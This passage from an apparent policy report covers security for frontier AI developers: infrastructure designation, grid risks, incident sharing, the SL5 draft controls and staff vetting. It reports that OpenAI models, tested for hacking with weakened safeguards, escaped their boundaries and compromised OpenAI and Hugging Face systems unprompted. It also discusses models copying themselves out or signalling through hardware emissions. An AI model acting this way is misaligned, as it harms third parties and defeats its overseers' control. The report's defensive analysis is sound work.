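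Other industries have asked for the same status. Hayden mentions cloud computing and space, and describes the effort for space as a struggle to find an agency to take responsibility for it. When President Biden renewed the list of sectors in April 2024, he left space systems out. Senior officials explained that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one did not make sense. They also left out the bioeconomy because they did not consider its risks distinctive enough.

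ARI replies that AI differs from both because no existing authority covers its risks and because it faces threats such as data poisoning, distillation and the theft of weights. This reply is only partly convincing. ARI's main argument for designation is that AI has become part of almost every other sector, but officials gave the same reason for refusing to designate space. Its argument from distinctive threats is better, but two of those threats, distillation and the theft of weights, fit the statutory definition of critical infrastructure poorly and are a better reason for security rules than for designation.

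A simpler alternative is to protect AI through existing sectors. Montgomery (2026), in testimony to a House subcommittee, treated data centres as an evolving part of the communications and information technology sectors, along with telecommunications networks and space-based systems. This approach would avoid a contest over a new lead agency, but it would leave data centres answering to several agencies, an arrangement the American Security Project blames for inconsistent rules.

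Kolasky's objection would apply to either approach. CyberScoop quotes him as saying that the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning". For instance, electricity has mandatory security standards, but the chemical sector no longer does. Telling AI companies to work like the other sectors would not settle which one to resemble.

Designation also raises concerns about civil liberties. Boguslaw reports that industry groups want it partly because it would let AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about American citizens. Sources told the magazine that the main effect would be closer surveillance of people who criticise AI. The sources are anonymous and the policy does not exist yet, but the worry has some basis. If officials ask companies to report threats that police should investigate, such as explosives thrown at a generator,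 companies may also report peaceful protesters. A designation could limit this by narrowly defining what companies may share about individuals.

As of 20 November 2026, when Boguslaw wrote, the United States had not designated AI companies or data centres as a sector.

### ANCHOR-CI

Companies may be able to get some of these benefits without a new sector. On 1 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security introduced the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience–Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), a group of councils in which officials and companies can discuss threats and weaknesses in private. It replaces the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which the department ended in March 2025. In the 16-month gap, the oil and gas industry stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government, according to *Washington Aims To Get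 Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute.

CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* lists four kinds of council, covering the designated sectors, particular industries, regions, and threats that cross sectors, such as a newly discovered software flaw. The department exempted all of them from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which would otherwise require open meetings. HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure* reports that the arrangement runs for two years at first and that the secretary of homeland security can extend it.

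The biggest change is that CISA's director has the final say over who joins ANCHOR-CI, whereas industries picked their own representatives for CIPAC. Hayden told CyberScoop that the director can also add individual companies to existing sectors. CISA could therefore bring OpenAI or Anthropic into the information technology sector's council without waiting for the president to create an AI sector. It could also call a cross-sector meeting if a widely used model turned out to have a backdoor. But the councils only advise, so they could not make a developer fix anything.

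FDD thinks central control could let CISA act faster and include the companies whose failure would do the most damage. It also warns that companies share sensitive information only when they understand and trust how members are chosen. It recommends that CISA publish its criteria and let industries nominate people. Trust would matter a great deal in AI, where the few companies with the most information to share with each other are also close rivals. Kolasky considers it an open question whether ANCHOR-CI will work better than the council it replaced.

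### Britain's designation and the law that followed

The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, its first addition to the list since 2015. The designation gave operators no new security duties. The government set up a team of officials to watch for threats to data centres, and promised operators priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre and help coordinating with the emergency services.

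Ministers sought those duties through separate legislation, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025. As introduced, the bill covers data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for its own use. Operators would have to manage risks to their systems, notify regulators of a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. Serious breaches of these duties could bring a fine of up to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Union similarly imposes cybersecurity duties on data centre and cloud providers through its NIS2 Directive, without a special designation.

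The British threshold is a hundredth of the one the American Security Project proposes. The British government was mainly concerned with the ordinary services that data centres support, such as health records and banking, and even a fairly small centre can matter a great deal to a hospital. The American proposal targets the largest AI sites.

Neither approach deals directly with frontier developers. The British duties would fall on the data centre's operator, which is often not the company whose model runs there. An operator could fully comply, and a spy could still copy the weights from the developer's research network or bribe an engineer to do it. Britain's example therefore supports designating first and regulating afterwards, but it offers more guidance on keeping data centres running than on protecting weights from theft.

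### Protecting the grid from data centres

Electricity regulators are concerned with data centre security because a large data centre can endanger the grid. An aluminium smelter changes its power use slowly enough for grid operators to react, but the chips in an AI data centre can all stop or start together, so a very large site could drop or add gigawatts in a fraction of a second. Engineers have already seen a mild form of this problem during AI training, when tens of thousands of chips paused to save their progress and power use swung by tens of megawatts. Operators ran dummy calculations to keep it steady.

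An attacker could cause the same swings on purpose. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes an intruder who takes over the software that schedules a data centre's work and repeatedly starts and stops enormous jobs. In 2026 it proposed that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) tell NERC to write critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards for large data centres. Until those took effect, FERC would offer data centres a faster connection to the grid if they agreed to cut their power use when asked and to meet interim security conditions.

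The conditions resemble the CIP standards that utilities already follow. A data centre would list every system that communicates with the grid, separate those systems from its office and AI networks, control remote access by suppliers, and warn the grid operator of any cyber incident that could affect the site's power use. An outside party would attest to the safeguards before the site switched on and periodically afterwards.

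NERC has been moving towards its own rules. It proposed registering data centres that contribute to a connected load of at least 20 megawatts, connect at 60 kilovolts or more, and host at least 1 megawatt of computing. In May 2026 it issued an alert requiring utilities and grid operators to act on the risks, and published voluntary guidance that includes cybersecurity. It also committed to filing binding standards with FERC by 31 December 2026, but the first phase covers matters such as modelling, electrical protection and communication with grid operators, and leaves out security. IFP expects no enforceable duties of any kind before 2028.

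It sees the delay as dangerous because AI models are getting better at this kind of attack. In March 2026, the best model completed an average of 1.4 of the seven steps in a simulated attack on a power plant's cooling tower. By May, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed all seven in three of ten attempts.

CIP standards for data centres would do little to protect model weights. They would apply to equipment such as load-management software, backup generators and the links to the grid operator. Copying a model from the developer's research network does not change how much electricity the building uses, so the theft would not count as an incident under these rules. There is some overlap, since separating the cooling controls from the AI servers closes one route an intruder might take to the weights. But a site could pass an inspection of all its grid-facing systems even if hundreds of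 employees can download the model.

NERC would have difficulty extending the standards to cover weights, because its legal authority concerns the reliability of the power system. The incentive in IFP's proposal, a quick grid connection, is more promising. Dominion, the utility serving the data centre cluster in Virginia, had about 70 gigawatts of requests from large users in February 2026, nearly three times its record demand. A quick connection is worth a great deal to a developer in that queue, possibly more than avoiding a fine. Congress could in principle make the quick connection conditional on protecting weights as well, although sites that generate all their own power could avoid this condition by staying off the grid.

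### Shared warnings

Even a well-defended developer benefits when its rivals report attacks. Suppose a foreign intelligence service tries the same method of stealing model weights on five developers in turn, with a 10 per cent chance of success at each. The chance that it succeeds at least once is 41 per cent. If the first developer notices the attempt and warns the other four, and the warning cuts their risk to 2 per cent each, the overall chance falls to 17 per cent. The developer that gives the warning gains nothing from it directly and may have to admit an embarrassing weakness, so each company would like the others to share more than it wants to share itself.

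Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society for *AI Security Priorities*. Better sharing of information and incident reports ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. For cost-effectiveness, it ranked sixth and plans for responding to incidents ranked third. Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of them work for companies that sell AI security services, but those companies would benefit less obviously from an information-sharing body than from, say, a requirement for red-teaming.

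In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department and the Office of the National Cyber Director to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). It would be the first ISAC that does not belong to a particular sector, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that in February 2026 CISA's Nick Andersen described the center as the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date.

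The plan describes an ISAC that would circulate warnings about AI security across the existing infrastructure sectors. It could warn a water utility, for example, that attackers had found a way to manipulate a common AI assistant. Frontier developers need different warnings, about attempts to recruit their engineers or copy their models through mass queries. One ISAC could serve both groups, but developers are unlikely to describe an attack on their weights to thousands of utilities and banks. They would probably need a smaller group within it whose members hold security clearances.

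Companies can already share information voluntarily. CISA (2025) published a playbook on how AI companies, other firms and government agencies can exchange information about AI security incidents and weaknesses. In an April 2026 memorandum cited by ARI, the White House told agencies to work with companies against "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Neither document requires developers to report attacks.

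### Who does what after a failure

Sharing a warning is of limited use if nobody has decided how to respond to it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' published safety policies are mainly about prevention. They specify which tests a model must pass and when the company will withhold it, but cover much less about how the company, its rivals, cloud providers and the government would act together if prevention failed.

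If a developer's model weights are stolen, no one can recall them. The developer might want to keep the theft quiet while it investigates, but other developers would need to know quickly so they could look for the same intruder. Cloud companies could watch for customers running the stolen model, but only if someone told them how to recognise it. Under current policies, these organisations might first discuss such questions during the emergency.

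Mengesha points to older fields that agreed in advance on how to coordinate, report and classify incidents. American infrastructure sectors have lead agencies that bring companies together. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so officials in different countries do not have to argue about what counts as "serious". AI has no equivalent, and its incidents are harder to classify. If a model copied itself to an outside computer but did nothing further, companies might disagree about whether it was an emergency.

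The proposed solution is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write the scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan for responding to these scenarios, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans for gaps and conflicts, then test them in exercises. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation or better access to government contracts. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

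The argument for doing this early draws partly on experimental games about climate change, in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. They cooperated much less when they did not know how much would be enough. Mengesha expects AI companies to behave the same way while they are unsure where the danger lies and what their rivals would do. This is plausible, although players in a game have less at stake than companies and cannot talk to a regulator.

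The proposal's main weakness, also seen in other industries, is that a company can file a plan it has neither the means nor the intention to carry out, like the chemical plant with the missing fence. Mengesha acknowledges this danger and warns that filed plans could create false confidence. He suggests starting with willing companies and regular exercises, arguing that partial coordination is better than none. Exercises would expose an empty plan more reliably than reviewing documents would, if the company had to show it could do what it had promised, such as cutting off access to a model within an hour.

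### Antitrust limits on cooperation

Competition law forbids rivals to agree to raise prices or restrict what they sell. Companies that exchange technical signs of an attack run little risk of breaking it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removed most of the remaining risk by exempting exchanges made for cybersecurity purposes from antitrust law. Congress let the act lapse in September 2025 and then extended it only to 30 September 2026. The American Security Project urged Congress to replace these temporary extensions with a permanent law.

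Groups that companies run themselves have less protection than those the government convenes. After CIPAC closed, some infrastructure companies formed their own coalition. Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, warned that such groups lack the government intelligence and antitrust immunity that had supported earlier work, according to the newsletter CyberMaterial. ANCHOR-CI restores a government forum, but its exemption from the open-meeting law only allows companies to meet in private, and agreements they reach there could still be illegal.

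The risk grows when companies discuss holding back a product, which could discourage the kind of planning that Mengesha recommends. A company that shares an intruder's address with its rivals is giving a warning, but if it tells them it will suspend a model after a theft and they say they would do the same, a lawyer may see an agreement to restrict supply. Filing plans separately with a public authority would reduce the risk, because the companies would not be negotiating with each other. The authority would have to harmonise the plans carefully, since passing one company's intentions to another could recreate the risk.

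Congress could reduce the uncertainty with a formal exemption, or regulators could do so with guidance. The guidance could list the subjects that developers may safely discuss, such as signs of an attack, stolen credentials and ways to recognise a copied model. It could also explain when developers would need to involve the government in a joint decision to withdraw a model.

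## Which security controls have been adapted for AI developers?

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to adapt Special Publication 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, for frontier AI. American organisations with demanding security needs often start from this catalogue and adapt it to their own systems, as FedRAMP did for cloud services.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote version 0.1 of the group's draft standard and updated it in June 2026 without changing the version number. Security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies helped, but do not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft's 43 controls cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff. A complete standard would add them to the controls that the Department of Defense already requires for cloud systems holding secret information.

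### How an overlay works

NIST's catalogue of security controls has to suit both a tax office and a weapons laboratory, so many of the controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. An overlay adapts the controls to one kind of system by filling in some of the blanks and explaining what each control means for that system. The original controls stay in force, and an organisation that already follows the catalogue can see from the overlay what it would have to change.

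NIST's control AC-3(2), for example, requires organisations to enforce dual authorisation for "organization-defined privileged commands and/or other actions". Two authorised people must approve each action. NIST also advises organisations to rotate the pairs, which makes collusion harder, and to consider emergencies in which waiting for a second person could endanger the public.

Thiergart and colleagues keep this text and add guidance for AI developers. The most important actions involve "covered models" (models a developer has decided need SL5 protection) and the cryptographic keys that protect them. To copy a covered model's weights, an engineer would need a colleague's approval, and one of the two would have to belong to the most thoroughly vetted tier of staff. The system would enforce the rule, for instance by splitting a key so that neither person could use it alone.

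The draft still lets each developer decide which actions require two people. One developer might include only copying the weights, while another also includes changing the software that reads them, and both would comply. Other controls give developers less choice. NIST lets an organisation decide where to install pairs of interlocking doors that stop an intruder from following an employee inside, but the SL5 version requires them at every entrance to and exit from a secure area.

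| NIST control | General requirement | SL5 version |
|---|---|---|
| Dual authorisation, AC-3(2) | Two people approve chosen actions | Two people approve operations on covered models, one of them from the top vetting tier |
| Authorised software, CM-7(5) | Only listed programs may run | Only tested and signed code may run where it can reach the weights |
| Preventing exfiltration, SC-7(10) | Stop information from leaving, and test the defences | Hardware limits how fast any data can leave |
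| Device identification, IA-3 | Chosen devices prove their identity before connecting | AI chips prove their identity to each other before exchanging data |
| Malicious code protection, SI-3 | Detect and remove harmful code | Poisoned training data and manipulative prompts also count as harmful code |

The adapted control in the last row differs most from its original. Antivirus software looks for programs that do something harmful when they run, but a poisoned training example may be an ordinary-looking paragraph. Classing poisoned examples as malicious code obliges developers to look for them but doesn't provide a reliable way to find them.

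### What the SL5 draft is designed for

The controls in the draft are meant to withstand OC5 operations, the strongest class on RAND's scale. Attackers at this level might recruit an employee, alter equipment before delivery, break into a building or pick up the faint radio signals that computers give off. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect covered models, the data that goes into them, the research behind them and the outputs that a rival could use to copy them.

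One very restrictive design is meant for a developer that is close to automating its own AI research. It assumes that, at that stage, a model earns more of its value by doing research inside the company than by serving customers. This makes the design more practical, because the protected network has no parts that the public can reach.

A developer that also sold access to its best model would need to run a copy somewhere else, which a thief could target. The developer could avoid this risk by keeping its best model for internal research and selling a weaker one. But the draft lets each developer set the level of capability at which a model becomes "covered", so a company under commercial pressure could set that level just above the capability of the model it wants to sell.

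### An isolated network with a stricter inner zone

An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The SL5 network would be air-gapped but could link several data centres and offices over encrypted lines. Traffic on each line would pass through at least two encryption devices made by different suppliers, so that a flaw or backdoor in one device would not expose the traffic.

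The weights would be kept in smaller zones called weight enclaves, each inside a single building. Developers would train and run covered models there, and do any research that requires looking directly at the weights. Engineers could not write and run code interactively in an enclave. They would have to write it elsewhere, test it and have it cryptographically signed before it could run there.

Outside the enclaves, researchers would have more freedom. A covered model could design an experiment and write its code, which would run on separate machines with limited privileges. Most experiments could then go ahead without a full human review of each program, while unreviewed code would be kept away from the weights.

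An incident at OpenAI illustrates why the separation matters. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models broke out of their intended boundaries during internal tests of their hacking ability, which were run with reduced safeguards. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had instructed them to target it. A working air gap would have kept the models from reaching Hugging Face, but protecting OpenAI's internal systems would have required the inner boundaries to hold as well.

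### A speed limit on stolen weights

Even an enclave has to send out some data, such as a model's answers and the results of experiments. The draft requires hardware that caps how fast data can leave, whatever the software on either side does. An intruder might take over every computer in the enclave and still be unable to send the weights out quickly.

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2 million megabytes. Copying them out at 1 megabyte a second takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. At a tenth of that speed, it takes about 231 days, which gives the developer months to notice the leak. By then, newer models may have overtaken the stolen one.

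The slower limit still allows a good deal of useful work. The enclave could send out a tenth of a megabyte every second, or roughly 17,000 words of plain text. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to use even less bandwidth. A developer could remove the model's working notes and send only its final answers, or combine the results of many experiments before releasing them. The covered model could also write a high-level research plan and leave a less capable model outside the enclave to fill in the details.

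Theft could take less time than in this example for two reasons. A thief who can compress the weights to a quarter of their size, perhaps with some loss of quality, needs 58 days instead of 231. A thief who has broken into ten enclaves holding the same model can take a different tenth from each and finish in 23 days. A developer would therefore have to base the limit on the size of the smallest useful copy of the model and the total outflow from all its enclaves. The draft does not yet give specific limits.

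On the other hand, the thief has to share the limit with the enclave's normal traffic. If using more than a tenth of the limit would look suspicious, a theft under the 1-megabyte limit also takes 231 days. For this reason, the draft asks developers to monitor the traffic, with the hardware limit in place in case monitoring fails.

A limit on transfer speed offers almost no protection for algorithmic secrets. A 20-page description of a new training method might be 60 kilobytes of plain text, which could be sent out in less than a second even at the slower speed. For these secrets, the draft has to rely on the air gap, secure rooms and trustworthy staff.

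### Training across several sites

The speed limit could seriously hinder a developer that spreads one training run over several data centres, because the sites have to combine their updates to the model regularly. Under the draft, enclaves cannot connect to each other directly, and any transfer too large for the speed limit must travel on encrypted drives.

Suppose two sites exchange 2 terabytes each time they combine their results. Each exchange would take under three minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, but 23 days under the 1-megabyte-per-second limit. A courier making one delivery a day would be much faster than the limited connection, letting the sites combine their results 90 times in three months. The 100-gigabit link could carry those 90 exchanges in four hours.

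Thiergart and colleagues accept that spreading a training run across sites may not be feasible under this rule. They give one example of how it might work, which they call speculative. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts, each site would train separately for a day before couriers carried the updates between sites.

They list the question as unresolved because they are unsure whether any long-distance link can be made safe against the strongest states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If it can, the rule could be relaxed and training across sites would become much easier. Otherwise, a developer would have to fit its most important training runs into one place, which would need a very large power supply and give a saboteur one obvious target.

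### Secure buildings

The draft takes its building rules from Intelligence Community Directive 705, which covers the rooms where American officials handle their most sensitive intelligence. All equipment on the SL5 network would be in "red zones" built to these rules. The walls, floor and ceiling would form an unbroken barrier and muffle conversations. The zones would have no windows unless a safety code required them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. People without the highest level of staff clearance would need an escort.

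Much of the expense comes from blocking stray signals. Electronic equipment gives off weak radio waves and changes its power use as it works, and a skilled eavesdropper can sometimes reconstruct information from either. Red zones therefore need radio shielding and filtered power supplies. The racks that run covered models need a further 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues add that the racks need shielding because an advanced model might learn to send messages out by varying its equipment's emissions, a risk that an ordinary intelligence office would not face.

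The SL5 draft is stricter than the government's own rules on cable routes. Intelligence facilities need hardened or alarmed routes only for unencrypted traffic, while the draft requires them for all enclave traffic that leaves a red zone, including encrypted traffic between buildings.

The draft is more lenient than the government about who approves a secure building. The government accredits its own secure rooms, but under the draft a developer's chief security officer or site manager would give the approval. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives real assurance. The record of defence contractors that vouched for their own security is a good reason to doubt that it does.

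Developers might not need every part of the directive. According to the draft, which parts a company needs depends on whether it is worried only about the theft of weights and keys, or also about sabotage, stolen research methods and models that act on their own. For instance, soundproofing does little to protect a terabyte file of model weights, but it does a good deal to protect conversations about how to train the next model.

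### Chips that do not trust their own computer

A host computer normally controls AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. An intruder who takes over the host may be able to read a model's weights from the accelerator's memory. The SL5 draft would have the accelerator protect itself even from its host.

Data would arrive at the accelerator encrypted. The chip would block the host's access to the relevant memory, decrypt the data, do its calculations and encrypt the results before restoring access. Traffic between accelerators would also be encrypted, so no one tapping the cables could read it. Each chip would carry a secret key from the factory, which it would use to prove its identity and show that it had started up with approved software. Because the weights have to be unencrypted while the chip is calculating, the chip would also need to resist physical tampering,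 perhaps by erasing its data when someone opens it.

Chips on the market did not meet these requirements when the draft appeared. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depended on a protected area of the host's processor for memory isolation and code checks, and the security claims for commercial chips did not cover physical attacks.

Even with signed code, an attacker may be able to combine approved operations that are each harmless alone into a sequence that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible defences. In the first, from a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, the chip checks that operations run in an approved order. The second bundles operations into larger blocks that engineers have checked for leaks. A developer could do the bundling without the chipmaker's help, but this would make its software more complicated. The draft does not settle whether either method can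 support ordinary training and research.

Developers cannot add most of these features after buying the chips, so they have to persuade the manufacturer to include them in the design years before delivery. Under the draft, developers would write the features into purchase contracts and test a sample of chips on arrival, for example by checking that they reject unsigned software.

### Suppliers and outside data

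Someone who alters a chip in the factory can bypass all of its built-in protections. The draft tells developers to keep an inventory of their suppliers, rank them by how much damage each could do, and assess them continually. Security terms in contracts would also apply to subcontractors, and developers would look into suppliers four or five steps up the supply chain. Inspectors would examine critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests before use and periodically afterwards.

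These rules come almost entirely from existing NIST guidance on supply chains, and the draft adds little that is specific to AI. They may be hard to follow where the market offers few alternatives. A developer cannot readily replace half the accelerators in a training cluster with another make, though it can fairly easily buy encryption devices from two companies. The draft recommends buying critical parts from several sources "where feasible" and taking other precautions where it isn't.

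The more original step is to treat training data as another supplied component. All outside data would first go to a holding area physically separate from the internal network. Automated tools would look for poisoned examples and other manipulative content, and people would review at least a sample of what the tools held back. The developer would also record which version of the tools checked each batch, so that it could recheck old data when better tools became available.

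### NIST's own AI guidance

NIST is working on its own overlays and published a concept paper for the project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), in August 2025. The project now appears as *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), because an executive order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents.

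The project plans overlays for five situations. Four concern organisations that use AI: adapting a generative model such as a chatbot, using a predictive model (one that makes forecasts or classifications), running a single AI agent and running several together. The fifth concerns AI developers and matters most for protecting weights. By late October 2026, NIST had released only the concept paper and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive models.

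A second NIST project, the Cyber AI Profile, is a little further along. A profile is less specific than an overlay. It takes the broad outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, such as controlling who has access to a system, and explains why they matter in a particular field. NIST published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025 and took comments until the end of January.

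NIST's profile, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, covers the security of AI systems, defence against attackers who use AI, and defenders' use of AI. Only the first deals with protecting a developer's models. NIST planned to publish a fuller public draft in 2026 and held three working sessions on it in April and May. In November, NIST was still reviewing comments.

European standards bodies are also writing technical rules. Their draft standard *Artificial intelligence* (2026), dated May, sets out cybersecurity specifications for AI systems.

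A developer that wants detailed guidance on guarding weights against a hostile state will therefore get more from the SL5 draft than from NIST's unfinished work. But NIST's documents are likely to have more influence once they are ready. Federal agencies already organise their security around the catalogue, and a regulator or government buyer could adopt a NIST overlay much more easily than a document from a private task force.

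### What developers say they do

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy ties its security to the capabilities of its models (Anthropic, 2023). The company's most powerful models fall under a set of protections called ASL-3. In October 2024 it published a non-binding list of the security controls it planned for ASL-3 and said many were already in place.

Under that plan, several people must approve access to the weights, and the access is temporary and as narrow as possible. Researchers use tools that do not give them direct access to the weights. Staff computers run only approved software. The security team searches offices for listening devices and plants fake weights that set off an alarm if an intruder touches them. Several of these measures resemble controls in the SL5 draft, but the plan did not include an air gap.

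Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated in October 2026, describes the goal of ASL-3 security as being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The company adds that it cannot promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers, and it does not claim to meet any of RAND's security levels.

ASL-3 differs from SL3 despite the similar numbers. As worded in 2025, ASL-3 was aimed at criminal groups, corporate spies and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. In May of that year Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from its scope. RAND's third class of attacker includes a disgruntled senior researcher, who could well count as a sophisticated insider. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and the version in force in December 2026 took effect in July.

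The roadmap also describes Anthropic's work on isolated networks, a stronger measure. In May 2026 the company postponed this work so that staff could concentrate on improving everyday security. It doubted that such networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to measure how much productivity fell. It had done less on the physical security the environments would need. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", which suggests that the experiment made at least part of the idea look more practical.

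Another prototype checks that a model's outputs came from a particular set of weights. This would help reveal tampering, which a limit on outgoing data cannot do. Anthropic has also begun to sign the text passing between its internal systems, and the signatures have exposed one rare and harmless fault. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own.

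Some of the controls that protect model weights from theft also help control the models. A model that tried to copy itself to an outside computer would face many of the same barriers as a spy trying to steal it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by models the company uses internally.

In the document describing the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI calls on governments to require by law that frontier developers, and the companies that host and use their models, secure the systems they control. It also argues that the incident shows a need for stronger standards across the industry.

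More companies may soon publish their plans. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to announce a timetable for "technical safety controls" by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for them by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The commitments are voluntary. They also refer to safety in general, so a company could meet them by controlling how its models behave while doing little about theft.

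Most judgements about AI developers' security come from the developers themselves. Anthropic, for example, decides whether it meets its own ASL-3 standard. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force judges that current best practice across the industry does not reach SL5, and that on the present path developers will probably automate AI research before they reach it. The task force has some inside knowledge because developers' staff contribute to its work, but it does not publish ratings for individual companies.

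### Would SL5 slow research down?

Frontier developers compete on speed, and SL5 would hinder much of their researchers' work. Engineers who can now try a code change on the model within a minute would have to wait for testing and a signature. They could not simply download a new software library, or work on the protected network from home, since every access point has to be in a red zone. A developer that accepted these restrictions while its rivals did not could lose its lead, and a company with weaker security might then have the most capable model.

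The SL5 Task Force replies that developers do not have to work this way yet. It wants them to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Developers would start now on the parts that take a long time, such as shielded buildings and chips with the necessary features, and adopt the disruptive working rules only when they are needed.

Preparing for SL5 before working under it could save a lot of research time. If SL5 slowed research by 20 per cent, a developer working under it for three years would lose about seven months of progress. A developer that spent two years preparing and worked under it only in the third would lose about two and a half months, plus the cost of the preparations. The 20 per cent figure is hypothetical, and the draft gives no estimate. Tests like Anthropic's with isolated environments could provide one, but the company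 has not included the results in its roadmap.

Preparing early has its own risks. A developer might pay for the buildings and then keep postponing the switch to SL5, because each month of delay helps it against its competitors. Switching to SL5 also doesn't protect weights that a spy has already copied. The developer would have to act at least six months before its models became worth an OC5 operation, and it may not foresee when that will be.

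The timetable may already be too slow. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers in AI and other fields. The SL5 draft was written for that situation, which could arrive a year or more before the first developer can activate SL5. In the meantime, developers could adopt the parts that need no new buildings or chips. Capping outgoing data, requiring a second approval to copy weights and banning unsigned code near them would all make theft harder, though none would bring a developer to SL5.

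## How should AI developers vet staff and organise their security teams?

Encryption and isolated networks do little to stop an employee who has permission to work with the model. The SL5 draft therefore adds rules about whom a developer should trust and how it should monitor them. Nuclear plants and electricity companies have worked under similar federal rules for years.

### Two insider cases

Gekker and colleagues cite two cases to argue that ordinary hiring checks are too weak for AI companies. In one, a former Google engineer was convicted of taking thousands of pages of trade secrets, about custom hardware and the software used to train advanced models, to benefit China. In the other, North Korean operatives used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get IT jobs at American companies. Some ran "laptop farms", where an accomplice in the United States keeps the company's laptops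 switched on so the worker appears to be there.

The two cases call for different defences. Taking fingerprints in person could expose someone using a stolen identity. It would not have stopped the Google engineer, who really was the person Google had hired, so monitoring what staff open and copy matters more in cases like his. A recorder hidden in a meeting room by an insider would get around every control on the weights, and the company would have to search its rooms to find it.

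### Vetting at nuclear plants and electricity companies

The US regulation *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (eCFR) requires "high assurance" that people with access are trustworthy and reliable. It covers anyone who may enter sensitive areas alone and anyone who could affect the plant's safety or security by computer, including remotely. The second category would matter more to an AI developer, because an engineer can copy model weights without going near the machine that holds them.

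A plant needs the applicant's signed consent before it starts vetting them. It then confirms the person's identity, examines their full criminal and credit history, and speaks to referees outside the family. It contacts every employer from the past year and the main employer in each month of the two years before that. A psychologist or psychiatrist oversees a standard test for every applicant. They also interview people whose results raise concerns and everyone in the most critical jobs.

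The checks continue after the person starts work. Employees must learn to recognise worrying behaviour in colleagues, pass an exam on it and report what they see. They must also report their own arrests, and an official reviews their access on the day the report arrives. Supervisors review each person every year. The plant repeats the criminal and credit checks every five years, or every three for people such as security managers, network administrators and reactor operators.

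The rule also gives applicants some protection. They can see and correct the information the plant collects. Anyone the plant turns down can learn the reasons, add information and ask for an impartial internal review. The plant must still keep them out in the meantime, and other plants can see the refusal.

Electricity companies run less intrusive background checks. Under NERC's *CIP-004-7*, they confirm the identity of people with access to important grid systems and check seven years of criminal records, then repeat the check at least every seven years. The standard's rules on access itself are stricter. Each quarter, a company must confirm that everyone with access has an authorisation on record. When someone's employment ends, it must remove their physical and remote access within 24 hours. An AI developer could adopt these two rules quickly, since neither requires an investigation.

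The nuclear and grid rules are both changing. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June, would revise nuclear security rules and drug and alcohol testing. American Nuclear Society's *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* describes a move towards performance-based standards, including for access authorisation. For the grid, Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) reports that regulators have approved revised standards that take effect in April 2028. The revised standards accommodate virtual machines, which let one physical computer do the work of several. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) lists the personnel standard among those affected.

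### The SL5 draft's five staff levels

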